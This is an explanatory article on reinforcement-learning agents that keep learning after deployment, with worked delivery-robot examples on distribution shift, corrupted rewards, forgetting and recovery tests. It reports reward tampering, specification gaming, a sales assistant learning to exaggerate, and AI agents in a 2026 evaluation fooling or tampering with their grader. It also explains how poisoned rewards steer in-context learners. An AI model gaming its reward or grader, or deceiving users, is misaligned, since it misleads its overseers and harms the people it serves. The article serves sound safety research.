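# Online adaptation of reinforcement-learning agents after clean training: recovering from distribution shift and corrupted feedback

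## Trained agents, changing conditions and unreliable feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, that indicates how well it is doing, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Engineers usually train agents in a simulator or a laboratory, where they control what the agent observes and can check the rewards. Training is called clean when the observations and rewards are what the designer intended. After training comes deployment, when the agent acts in the setting it was built for.

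Conditions in deployment often differ from those in training, which is known as distribution shift. Some of the feedback may also be wrong, because a sensor has failed or because somebody gains from misleading the agent. Online adaptation changes the agent's behaviour during deployment based on what it experiences there. This can recover performance lost to distribution shift, but it also lets anyone who can alter the feedback influence how the agent behaves.

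### A delivery robot and its policy

Small wheeled robots now carry food and parcels along pavements. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) reports that they have moved from pilot tests into commercial service, with DoorDash and Uber Eats launching deliveries in cities such as Los Angeles and Miami, and that their travel times remain hard to predict. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to teach such a robot to get from a shop to a customer's door.

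The robot's state is its situation at a given moment, including where it is, how much battery charge it has left and what is in front of it. Its actions are the things it can do, such as turning, waiting or crossing the road. The environment is everything outside the agent, and the environment's dynamics are the rule by which one state leads to the next, given an action. The reward might be a number of points for each parcel delivered, minus a small penalty for every minute on the road. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. A policy can be as simple as a lookup table, but for a robot with a camera it is normally a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

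Reward measures the present step only. A robot waiting at a red light earns nothing and loses time, yet it may be in a good position, because the customer lives just across the road. The value function captures this. It gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it keeps to its policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the discount favours the quicker route (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

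Many training methods split the agent into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as evaluating the consequences of those actions and producing the signal from which the actor learns. Suppose the critic assigns a street corner a value of 6. The robot turns left there, receives a reward of −1 for the time taken, and reaches a spot with an estimated value of 3. Without discounting, the outcome is −1 + 3 = 2, which is 4 less than the critic's estimate for the corner. Training then makes the left turn less likely and lowers that estimate. Over millions of steps, these corrections produce a competent policy.

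At some point the engineers stop the corrections and ship a frozen policy, whose behaviour rule no longer changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, call this usual practice "train-then-fix" and find it throughout the field's history, from the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo to controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. An ordinary frozen policy uses neither the critic nor the reward, so the robot would drive exactly as before if the company unplugged the reward sensor.

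This causes problems when conditions change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) gives the example of KataGo, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo. Researchers found a strategy that beat it in 14 games out of 15, and the program did not learn from its defeats.

### Four things that can change

The designer wants the agent to maximise the true reward, but the agent receives the observed reward, which can differ from it. This distinction makes it possible to separate four changes that a deployed robot may face.

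The robot's observations may change. If a technician fits a new camera, or mud dries on the lens, the same kerb produces a different image. Although the streets are the same, the link between what the robot sees and what it should do has changed.

The dynamics may change, so that the same action has a different result. For example, rain lengthens braking distances, a robot's joints wear, or a building site closes a footpath. Robots trained in simulation face this change as soon as they are deployed because, as Behdin and colleagues point out, friction, mass and inertia are difficult to model precisely.

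What people want from an agent may change. A company might decide that its delivery robots must keep away from a playground, or that a quiet delivery matters more than a fast one. The streets and sensors are the same, but the old behaviour is now wrong. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents in changing environments, notes that a record of excellent behaviour from before such a change can become actively misleading after it.

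Finally, the channel that reports reward may fail. The sensor that confirms a parcel's arrival may stick, or a competitor may flood the rating system with complaints. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal model of this problem. It describes a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, although the true reward there remains low.

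Of the four, only a fault in the reward channel leaves the task unchanged, if the task is to choose the actions that earn the most true reward given what the robot observes of its surroundings. New images, new dynamics and new wishes all change which actions those are. When a reward sensor sticks, a policy that was right at the end of clean training is still right, so the best response is to keep following it. But a learning agent receives only the observed reward, not the true one. If the reading for a familiar route drops to zero, the cause may be a closed footpath, a new company rule or a loose wire, and the agent cannot tell which from the reading alone.

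Existing classifications do not always treat corrupted feedback as a separate case. Run and Ding list rewards, dynamics, observations and several other things that can change, but they place corrupted signals under how well the agent can perceive a change. Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change after deployment, which are the agent's own influence on its surroundings, outside changes in dynamics, evolving goals and novelty. None of these covers a false reward. They acknowledge that a degrading sensor can corrupt the learning signal, and they restrict their argument for continued learning to settings where that signal "exists and can be trusted". Much of the difficulty in practice arises in settings where the signal is missing or unreliable.

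### Adaptation through weights and through context

An agent can adapt by changing its weights. It carries on with the procedure of training: act, compare the outcome with the estimate, adjust the network. Run and Ding write the update as

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; recent experience)

where θ stands for the weights, L for a measure of error, ∇L for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The experience may be discarded afterwards, because its effect is now in θ′.

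The other route keeps the weights fixed and relies on context, the stored history that the network takes as input along with the current observation. The policy becomes π(a | o, C), the probability of action a given observation o and context C. Suppose C holds the route, time and reward of each of the robot's last two hundred trips. After a few failed trips over a bridge, the network makes a different choice because its input has changed. The leading hypothesis about how this works, according to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is that the network acquires a learning algorithm during training and runs it each time it computes an action. One way to bring this about is to train the network on complete records of other agents learning, including their early mistakes, so that it learns to reproduce the improvement as well as the final skill.

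Giving an agent a long history as input does not prove that it adapts, since its network may ignore the history. Run and Ding propose testing for adaptation by giving the agent the same observation with two different histories and checking whether its actions change in the direction that the better evidence supports.

Deleting an in-context agent's history returns it to its behaviour at delivery, but an agent that has rewritten its weights can go back only if somebody kept a copy of the original weights. Context is also finite, so adding new trips eventually means removing old ones, and the choice of which trips to keep also affects the agent's behaviour.

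### Why false rewards mislead only an agent that uses them

An ordinary frozen policy, π(a | s), does not take reward as an input, so if an attacker replaces every reward during deployment, the robot will still take the same actions in the same states. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, suggest that this is why earlier research on reward poisoning, the deliberate alteration of the rewards a learner sees, dealt mostly with attacks during training. They then show that an agent that adapts through context lacks this protection. Its rewards are part of C, so false ones can change its behaviour even though its weights stay fixed.

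A small example shows how false rewards can mislead an agent that keeps learning. The robot has two routes, the pavement and a courtyard, with true rewards of 8 and 3 per delivery, and clean training has given it exactly those estimates. It usually takes the route with the higher estimate but occasionally tries the other. After each trip, it moves that route's estimate halfway to the observed reward (a learning rate of 0.5). Then a faulty sensor in the courtyard starts reporting a reward of 9. Three trial trips raise the courtyard's estimate from 3 to 6, then to 7.5, then to 8.25. Because this is higher than the pavement's 8, the robot prefers the worse route from then on, whereas a frozen policy would have stayed on the pavement.

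Falsely low rewards can do more lasting harm than falsely high ones. If the pavement's sensor reports 0 on two trips, the robot's estimate for that route falls from 8 to 4 and then to 2, below the courtyard's 3. The robot then avoids the pavement, so after an engineer repairs the sensor, it gets no correct reading until it happens to try that route again. When the courtyard reading is falsely high, the robot corrects its estimate soon after the repair because it is still going there.

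A frozen policy is immune only to false rewards that arrive after training. False observations, such as a forged road sign or a jammed positioning signal, can still make it choose bad actions, because observations are its input. False rewards during training would already have shaped the policy, which is why it is so important to start from clean training. A frozen policy also ignores true rewards, so it cannot learn from them after deployment.

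### True reward and regret

Comparing agents under these conditions requires a measure that a faulty sensor cannot distort. Everitt and colleagues use regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best choice available. For example, in ten deliveries with the faulty courtyard sensor, the robot uses the pavement for four, tries the courtyard for three, and then, misled by the sensor, takes the courtyard for the last three.

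- Best available, the pavement every time: 10 × 8 = 80
- True reward the robot earned: 4 × 8 + 6 × 3 = 50
- Regret: 80 − 50 = 30

The observed reward over the same ten trips is 4 × 8 + 6 × 9 = 86. The robot has lost more than a third of its true reward, but an operator watching the observed figure would conclude that it was performing better than in training. The frozen policy has a regret of zero.

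If the sensors work but a building site cuts the pavement's true reward from 8 to 1, the frozen policy keeps to the pavement and earns 10 over ten deliveries. The courtyard would have earned 30, so the policy's regret is 20. The learning robot takes the pavement twice, which lowers its estimate of the pavement's reward to 4.5 and then 2.75, and then switches to the courtyard. It earns 2 × 1 + 8 × 3 = 26, for a regret of 4.

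When the change comes partway through, regret depends on the comparison used. Suppose the site opens after five of ten deliveries. The frozen policy earns 5 × 8 + 5 × 1 = 45. No single route earns more over the whole period, so the policy's regret against the best single route is zero. A robot that changes route on the right day earns 5 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 55, so the frozen policy's regret against that robot is 10. This second measure is called dynamic regret, which Murphy defines as a comparison with a sequence of policies, each optimal at its moment. Run and Ding prefer it for changing environments because a fixed comparison can make an agent that failed to adapt look better than it is.

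### The questions for a deployer

Anyone deciding whether to let a clean-trained agent keep learning first needs to know whether it can recover, meaning regain the true reward it lost to a shift or corrupted feedback. They then need to know how to establish this. A rising observed reward is poor evidence, as the ten deliveries show, and a claim of recovery means little unless it is clear what the agent is being compared with.

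The ability to adapt also exposes an agent to manipulation. In the example, the learning rate controls both how quickly the robot recovers from a change and how easily false feedback misleads it. At a rate of 0.5, the robot abandons a blocked pavement after two trips, but three false courtyard readings are enough to mislead it. At 0.1, misleading it takes eighteen false readings, but it makes twelve wasted trips before it leaves the blocked pavement. Whether an agent can achieve a better trade-off between recovery speed and resistance to manipulation depends on what else it can learn about the source of its rewards.

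## Deciding whether a deployed agent should keep learning

A company with a trained agent can freeze the policy and rely on the variety of its training, retrain it from time to time, or let it learn continuously. The right choice depends on how fast conditions change and how much the company can trust the feedback.

### What each choice costs

A frozen policy can handle much change if its training covered that change. Engineers who expect wet pavements can randomly vary the friction in the simulator so that the robot learns to brake safely across the whole range. This technique, called domain randomisation, requires most of the computing and planning before deployment, since engineers must work out what to vary. It is enough when they know the range of conditions in advance. In a few cases, further learning cannot improve the policy at all. Behdin and colleagues cite a checkers engine that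 has provably solved the game.

Periodic retraining keeps engineers in control of each update. They collect records from deployment, discard those they distrust, train a new version and test it before release. Performance falls as conditions drift and recovers after each retraining, so the loss depends on how fast conditions change. For a robot whose joints wear over several years, monthly retraining may lose almost nothing, but an agent running a service whose demand shifts by the hour would be out of date most of the time.

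An agent that keeps learning after deployment can adapt without waiting to be retrained, but its updates affect its behaviour before anyone has inspected them. Behdin and colleagues accept retraining as a legitimate way to adapt, but they object that people decide when and how it happens, so the agent adapts only to changes that people notice. This human involvement is also retraining's main protection, because someone can reject bad feedback before the agent learns from it.

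### The argument for never stopping

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. Behdin and colleagues argue that most real deployments fit this definition.

The first is that no policy the agent can practically reach is optimal. This claim rests on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the real world is more complex than any agent inside it can represent. Even if a network could represent the best policy, there may not be enough time, data or computing power to find it.

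The second premise is that a reward signal still arrives after deployment. A recommendation system observes clicks, for example, and a ride-hailing platform records completed rides. Behdin and colleagues call a deployment that meets both conditions "measurable". They conclude that the best agent there keeps learning, because an agent that settles on one policy ignores information about how to improve it.

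The four sources of change make even a good policy go out of date. A recommendation system, for example, changes its users' tastes by what it shows them. An agent may also meet rare disasters that it had treated as impossible.

However, this conclusion is about the best possible learner, and a company has to choose among the learners it can build. The premises do not imply that a particular learning algorithm will outperform a frozen copy of itself. Behdin and colleagues separate continual learning problems from the algorithms meant to solve them, and they count the tendency to forget old skills as a fault of the algorithms. That distinction is fair in theory, but the algorithm's faults still affect the agent a company deploys.

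### A rusting pendulum

Behdin and colleagues illustrate their case with a simulated rod, hinged at one end, which the agent must swing upright and hold there by applying torque. The reward at each step is

r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001A²)

where θ is the rod's angle from upright, ω its speed of rotation and A the torque. The best possible reward is therefore zero, for a rod that stands still and upright without effort. In the "Rusting Pendulum" version, friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of time, plus some noise, so the torque that once raised the rod gradually becomes too weak.

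One agent learned throughout a single 250,000-step episode without resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further updates. Across 30 runs, the later copies did as well on an ordinary pendulum as the agent that kept learning. On a rusting pendulum, the copies deteriorated because they had never learned the larger torques it required, while the learning agent stayed close to the best achievable performance.

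This is good evidence that a frozen policy can fail under steady wear, but the conditions favored the learning agent. Its reward was always correct, the rust built up gradually, and it used a linear value function, which is less prone to forgetting than a deep network. Behdin and colleagues add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

### Lyft's matching system

The ride-hailing company Lyft offers evidence from a live service. Every few seconds, its software gathers the waiting riders and available drivers, gives each possible pair a weight, and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how Lyft began to learn these weights online. The system estimates V(s), the amount that a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts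 in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for that starting point is $225. After each match, the system adjusts it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, d the length of the trip and s′ the driver's situation at the destination. The delivery robot's critic made the same kind of correction at the street corner. Because V(s′) is high where drivers are scarce, the system favours trips that take drivers there. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above those of the previous week, then returned to normal a few days later.

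Lyft tested the system by switching whole regions between the old and new algorithms for a month. It could not split riders into two groups, because both would have drawn on the same drivers. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours. Under the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and extended the system to all its markets in 2021.

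Behdin and colleagues credit these gains to the system's ability to adapt online. The experiment does not isolate that ability, because the new algorithm differed from the old one in two ways. It kept learning, and it also considered where a trip would leave the driver, which the old, fixed algorithm gave little weight to. To separate the two effects, Lyft would have had to compare the new algorithm with one that used a value function learned from past data and then frozen for a week or so, as earlier ride-hailing systems did.

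### Whether the reward signal is reliable

The argument holds only if the reward signal is trustworthy. Behdin and colleagues count click-through rates, revenue and accepted code suggestions as reliable feedback. These figures can be accurate but misleading, since bots can generate clicks and a programmer may accept a suggestion that contains a bug. Lyft is better placed than most because its reward is a fare that the company sets and records itself.

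This condition is also hard to reconcile with the first premise. If the world is too complex for any training phase to cover, engineers cannot fully anticipate what will happen to the reward sensor either. A signal that was reliable at launch may fail for the same reasons that a policy goes out of date.

When a building site cuts the pavement's true reward to 1, a delivery robot with a frozen policy loses 2 on each delivery because it does not switch to the courtyard, which is worth 3. When a faulty sensor causes a learning robot to switch from a pavement worth 8 to the same courtyard, the robot loses 5 on each delivery. Ignoring the few trips it takes to switch, learning increases total reward only if the robot makes more than two and a half times as many deliveries during closures as during undetected sensor faults. A company that cannot estimate this ratio has no sound basis for expecting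 learning to help.

### Testing an agent that changes

A common argument for freezing a deployed agent is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly, record how it fails and release it knowing that it will not change. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world around the policy still changes, so the test results lose their value. They add that much research on safe reinforcement learning treats adaptation as necessary for safety.

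Freezing a policy makes testing easier, even though a test result does not stay valid forever. If a robot with a frozen policy starts to fail, engineers know the cause is in its surroundings or hardware, and they can reproduce the failure with the same policy. If the robot is still learning, its policy may have changed too. Freezing does not remove every risk, because attackers can also exploit a frozen policy through its observations.

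The problem is greater for general-purpose AI models, whose developers rely on extensive safety tests before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses an imaginary coding assistant to show how training and use merge once a model learns from its users. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues object to assessing such systems as if they were frozen. They call for evaluating how a system's behaviour changes over time, which requires tests throughout deployment. Behdin and colleagues likewise recommend continuous monitoring, along with a fallback policy that operators can activate if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

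### Changes to an agent's goals

Continued learning can also change what an agent is trying to do. Developers often train a model to complete tasks and then to follow rules of conduct while doing so. If the deployed model keeps learning from a reward that measures only completed tasks, nothing reinforces those rules. For instance, a sales assistant that learns from completed sales may learn to exaggerate. An analysis in Lawfare warns that biases or behaviours a developer has removed could re-emerge this way.

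*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this process mathematically. In each situation, an agent chooses between an action that completes its task and one that respects a rule of conduct. It counts how often its environment has rewarded each action and chooses between them in proportion to those counts. In the model, an agent can gradually lose conduct it learned from people if it later enters an environment that rewards only the task. This takes longer the more experience the agent has accumulated.

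Suppose people have rewarded an agent 80 times for good conduct and 20 times for completing the task, so it chooses good conduct 80% of the time. If it then enters a setting that rewards only the task, the counts are equal after 60 more rewards. With ten times the earlier experience (800 rewards against 200), reaching equal counts would take 600. But harm can begin well before the counts are equal. In the first case, 20 task-only rewards are enough to raise the share of task actions from 20% to 33%.

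Original training protects an agent less when its memory is limited. If the agent remembers only its last 100 experiences, and the earlier ones were evenly mixed, about 38 task-only rewards will change which behavior it favors, however long its original training lasted. This matters for agents that adapt through context, because they eventually lose their oldest records.

Brennan and colleagues found that memory and the choice of training target also mattered in small neural networks, though they do not claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models. The model shows how goals could drift, but not how quickly this would happen in a commercial system. It also points to built-in prohibitions as a remedy for the gravest cases. Experience cannot erode these prohibitions, which also means it cannot correct a mistaken one.

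Developers can also make the changes easier to inspect. The essay *angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours methods that store what a model learns as text over methods that alter its weights, since people can read text and delete it.

### Forgetting old skills

When a neural network learns a new task, the updates can overwrite weights that an earlier task depended on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to park a simulated car in spaces at four angles, one angle at a time, for 500,000 steps each.

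An agent using PPO, a common algorithm that discards experience after each update, lost most of its ability to park in the first kind of space soon after moving to the second. By the end of training, its performance score on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 0.904. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy that penalises changes to weights important for earlier tasks, reduced this drop only to 0.764 at best. Another agent, which stored its last million steps and kept training on them, kept the first skill until about step 1.25 million, when new data was pushing out the old. Agents trained on all four tasks mixed together learned them about as well as when they were trained on each one separately, so the networks had enough capacity for all four.

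Large pretrained models can keep learning with far less forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On one set of handling tasks learned in sequence, reinforcement learning raised average success from about 57% to 81%, while success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 percentage points. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also reports that such models forget much less than small ones trained from scratch.

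Hu and colleagues then changed parts of their method to find out what protected the old skills. Without low-rank updates, which add a small trainable component to each layer and leave the original weights unchanged, forgetting rose to 40.9 points. When they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, it rose to 78.7. They argue that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of actions the model already tries, so the model's behaviour changes gradually, whereas supervised training can force it towards actions it would almost never have chosen. A much smaller network also failed, with a final average success rate of 13%.

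The protection does not extend to every large model, however. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets!*, trained models that read images and text on five recent and varied tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting. Many algorithms penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, but they measure the movement on the current task. Luo and colleagues prove that what matters is the change on the old one:

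loss of reward on the old task ≤ B√(HD/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response, and D is the average difference between the old and new policies in situations from the old task. A model can stay close to its earlier behaviour on financial charts while its answers to medical questions change a lot. This may explain part of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues, whose robot tasks were much more alike.

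How much forgetting matters depends on whether old conditions return. An agent controlling a rusting hinge can safely forget how the clean hinge behaved, at least until a technician replaces the hinge. A delivery robot that spends the winter learning to drive on snow will need its summer skills again, so its operator should keep some summer records for training and test the robot on them throughout the winter.

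### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network slower to learn anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on a repeating cycle of eight languages and tested how efficiently a copy of each model could then learn Vietnamese. All of them eventually got worse at it. The two smallest models, with 5 million and 12 million weights outside their word tables, declined after the first cycle, and one with 83 million after the seventh. Across the range of sizes, the decline began at about

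T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T is the number of language blocks and P the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the problem by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula predicts a start after some 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which is far more experience than a single robot is likely to gather. Smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed the languages evenly throughout, so abrupt change is not the only cause.

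Abrupt change worsens plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that networks kept this ability much longer when one task blended into the next, and they suggest that the usual tests, which switch tasks suddenly, exaggerate the danger. The agent's settings also matter. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of randomness in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

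This evidence does not rule out continuous learning. A large pretrained model that learns related tasks through small updates may forget little, and loss of plasticity may be a distant concern. A small network trained from scratch and facing sudden changes is at much greater risk of both. Adapting through context avoids both kinds of damage to the weights, but Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a limited context can support enough exploration and learning over a long deployment.

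### A decision procedure

Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous learning when feedback continues after deployment, performance declines without intervention, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. Because they assume reliable feedback, a deployer also needs to ask who can influence it and whether an update can be reversed.

1. **Is feedback available?** If no reward reaches the agent in deployment, it cannot learn from reward there. The choice is then between a frozen policy, retraining on data gathered elsewhere, and methods that use only observations.
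2. **Does performance decay?** The operator can run a frozen copy in part of the service and track its true reward. If the copy holds up between scheduled retrainings, continuous learning adds risk for little gain.
3. **Who can influence the feedback?** Customers, competitors and staff may all be able to, and so may the agent. Brennan and colleagues recount how AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026 put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Where outsiders or the agent can alter the feedback cheaply, people should check the records before the agent learns from them, which in practice means periodic retraining.
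4. **Can the operator undo an update?** Saved weights or a cleared context will restore the old behaviour, as long as somebody notices the problem in time. They will not reverse an accident, or the change in users' tastes that a recommendation system has caused. Where a single mistake would be intolerable, a fixed prohibition should block the action whatever the agent has learned.

The answer may differ between parts of the same agent. A delivery robot could learn continuously from the travel times it measures with its own clock, provided the company saves a copy of the weights each night. Travel times change daily and are fairly hard for an outsider to falsify. Customer ratings are easier to manipulate, so staff might review them before a monthly retraining. The rule that keeps the robot out of a playground should stay outside the learning system.

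## Designing a test of recovery

To test whether an agent recovers, experimenters take it through four phases: clean training, the start of a change, a period of adaptation, and a return to the original conditions. They usually do this in simulation where, unlike with robots deployed on the street, they know for certain when the change began, what it altered and which rewards were false.

### Clean training and the onset of the change

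Clean training should continue until performance levels off. If the change comes sooner, the agent is still learning its original task, and that learning can be mistaken for recovery. Balloch therefore waited until most agents had converged before changing their environment.

The experimenter then chooses what to alter. Starting with one component is best, because a robot that meets a closed road and a faulty sensor on the same day may fail because of either. Run and Ding suggest, for example, switching the reward while leaving the observations and dynamics unchanged. An agent that only recognises a familiar place and repeats what used to work there will fail this test.

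Balloch sorts changes by their effect on the best solution. A "barrier" makes it longer, as when a closed footpath forces a detour. A "delta" replaces it with a different solution of similar length, and a "shortcut" makes a shorter one possible. Shortcuts need separate tests because the old policy still earns as much as before, so the agent has no drop in reward to prompt it to explore.

The change can also be sudden or gradual. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit that lets users set the timing of a change separately from its size. For example, a user can make a simulated pole heavier at every step while gravity changes randomly every third step. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a variation budget, which limits how far the environment can move towards a new, randomly generated one. In *DARLING* (2026), rewards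 change linearly over the whole run. One of its tasks has two long branches with nearly equal rewards, and the better branch changes during the run. An agent on the wrong branch loses little reward at any moment, so it gets only a weak signal that it should switch.

### What the agent may know during adaptation

An agent that is told about a change has an easier task than one that must detect it. NS-Gym offers three levels of notice: a bare signal that something has changed, the size of the change, or an up-to-date model of the environment. Keplinger and colleagues tested several methods on balancing a pole whose mass kept changing. Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating future moves, averaged 703 points with notice and 149 without. A network trained in advance scored about 100 either way. A test meant to predict performance in real use should give the agent only the notice it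 would get there.

Resets also make adaptation easier. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that a reset can restore used-up resources or rescue an agent from a bad position. An agent that isn't told about the reset may also wrongly learn that exhausted resources reappear by themselves. Behdin and colleagues likewise stress that a deployed agent cannot return to an earlier point in its history. If staff will collect a stranded robot in practice, the test can include that rescue, but it should count the lost time against the robot.

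Tuning can give an agent a less visible advantage. Researchers often try many learning rates over the agent's whole lifetime and report the best, but a company can't rerun a deployment to do the same. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) allows tuning on only a fixed percentage of the experiment's data. Under this limit, two standard algorithms generally performed poorly, while several methods designed to preserve plasticity did surprisingly well. For a test of recovery, the strictest version of this rule is to fix every setting before the change begins.

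### The return of clean conditions

Restoring the original conditions shows whether the agent kept its old skill. Run and Ding include this phase because an agent that relies only on recent experience can adapt well to the first change and then have to relearn everything when the old conditions return. After corrupted feedback, the phase also shows whether the damage continues once the fault has ended, as it can when false zero readings have taught a robot to avoid the pavement.

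The experimenter should measure performance immediately after the return and again later. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during a transition and then recovers. A single late measurement would miss this drop, and a single early one could make it look like permanent forgetting.

### Scoring with the true reward

Suppose a delivery robot earns a true return, or total true reward, of 1,000 a day at the end of clean training. Building work then closes several footpaths, and the robot's return falls to 400. After two weeks of learning, it earns 850 a day.

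recovery = (850 − 400) / (1,000 − 400) = 450 / 600 = 75%

Now suppose a faulty sensor also credits the robot with parcels it has not delivered. The robot learns to visit places where the sensor misfires, and its observed return climbs from 400 to 950 while its true return falls to 300. Recovery is 550/600, or 92%, when calculated from the observed return, but −100/600, or −17%, when calculated from the true return. The robot would have done better if it had stopped learning.

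The score must therefore come from a record of true reward that the agent never receives. If the agent could learn from that record, it would have a reliable signal that it will lack in deployment. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaner can raise its observed reward by covering dirt, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it, but neither trick raises the true reward. The cleaner trains on the observed reward, adjusted by penalties for these tricks, and never on the true reward.

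### Choosing a fair reference

Dividing by the loss from 1,000 makes sense only if a return of 1,000 is still possible. If the detours limit even a perfect robot to 900, the tested robot has recovered 450 of an available 500, or 90%. If the building work opens a new bridge that makes 1,200 possible, the tested robot has gained only 450 of an available 800, or 56%.

Running a change in both directions provides a reference score for each direction. Balloch ran one experiment in a maze where lava, harmless at first, became deadly. Agents that could cross the lava earned 0.992. After the change, two of the three learning methods settled at 0.971 and 0.972, because the safe route was longer. Both had recovered almost completely, since agents that faced deadly lava from the start, in the reverse version of the experiment, had earned at most 0.972.

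The best attainable return is usually unknown, as Keplinger and colleagues acknowledge. An experimenter can estimate it by training a separate agent at length under the new conditions with correct rewards, although the estimate will be too low if that agent is not optimal. This maximum may also change with the conditions. In Keplinger and colleagues' tests on a game of crossing a frozen lake, the best method averaged 0.97 when the agent moved in its intended direction 80% of the time, but only 0.67 when it did so 40% of the time.

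Recovery percentages also become unreliable when the drop in return is small. If the return falls only from 1,000 to 980, a chance difference of 10 points changes the recovery figure by 50 percentage points. For such small drops, it is better to report the returns themselves.

### The comparisons

A recovery score shows that performance rose, but other agents must face the same conditions before anyone can tell why. For the delivery robot, the true returns at the end of the adaptation period might be:

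- Frozen copy of the trained policy: 400
- Learning agent with correct rewards: 850
- Learning agent with some false rewards: 300
- Untrained agent learning from scratch with correct rewards: 700
- Informed reference, trained at length under the new conditions: 900

Learning raises the robot's final result by 450 when the rewards are correct. False rewards lower it by 550, which leaves the robot 100 below its frozen copy. Clean training puts the robot 150 ahead of an agent that learns from scratch, when both have had the same number of steps since the change. If learning from scratch had also reached 850, the old policy would have contributed nothing to the final result, though it might still have improved performance in the early days.

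The frozen copy has to run for the whole period. Suppose some footpaths reopen and the frozen copy's return rises from 400 to 600 without any learning. Then only 250 of the learning agent's 450-point improvement comes from adaptation.

Each comparison should use the same sequence of orders, weather and closures wherever possible. Run and Ding propose a comparison of this kind for agents that adapt through context, in which an agent receives the same records from after a change, with and without records from before it. The earlier records should show behaviour that was highly successful at the time, because an agent can easily ignore a weak example.

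### Measures of recovery

The depth of the drop, here 600, is the return before the change minus the frozen copy's return after it. Balloch calls this resilience, and also measures performance after one episode in the new conditions, which shows how quickly an agent can use its first evidence.

Time to recover is the number of steps before the return reaches a threshold fixed in advance. Two agents with the same final return can accumulate very different amounts of regret before reaching it. Suppose the daily returns of two agents climb steadily from 400 to 850, one over 20 days and the other over 200, when the best attainable is 900. Both average 275 of regret a day during the climb, so the slower agent accumulates 55,000 over 200 days. The faster one accumulates 5,500 during its climb and 50 a day for the remaining 180 days, a total of 14,500.

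Some studies score a learning agent by pausing it and testing a copy that always takes its preferred action. This measures what the agent has learned but leaves out the reward it lost by trying other actions. A deployer bears that loss, so cumulative regret should be calculated from the rewards the agent earned while learning.

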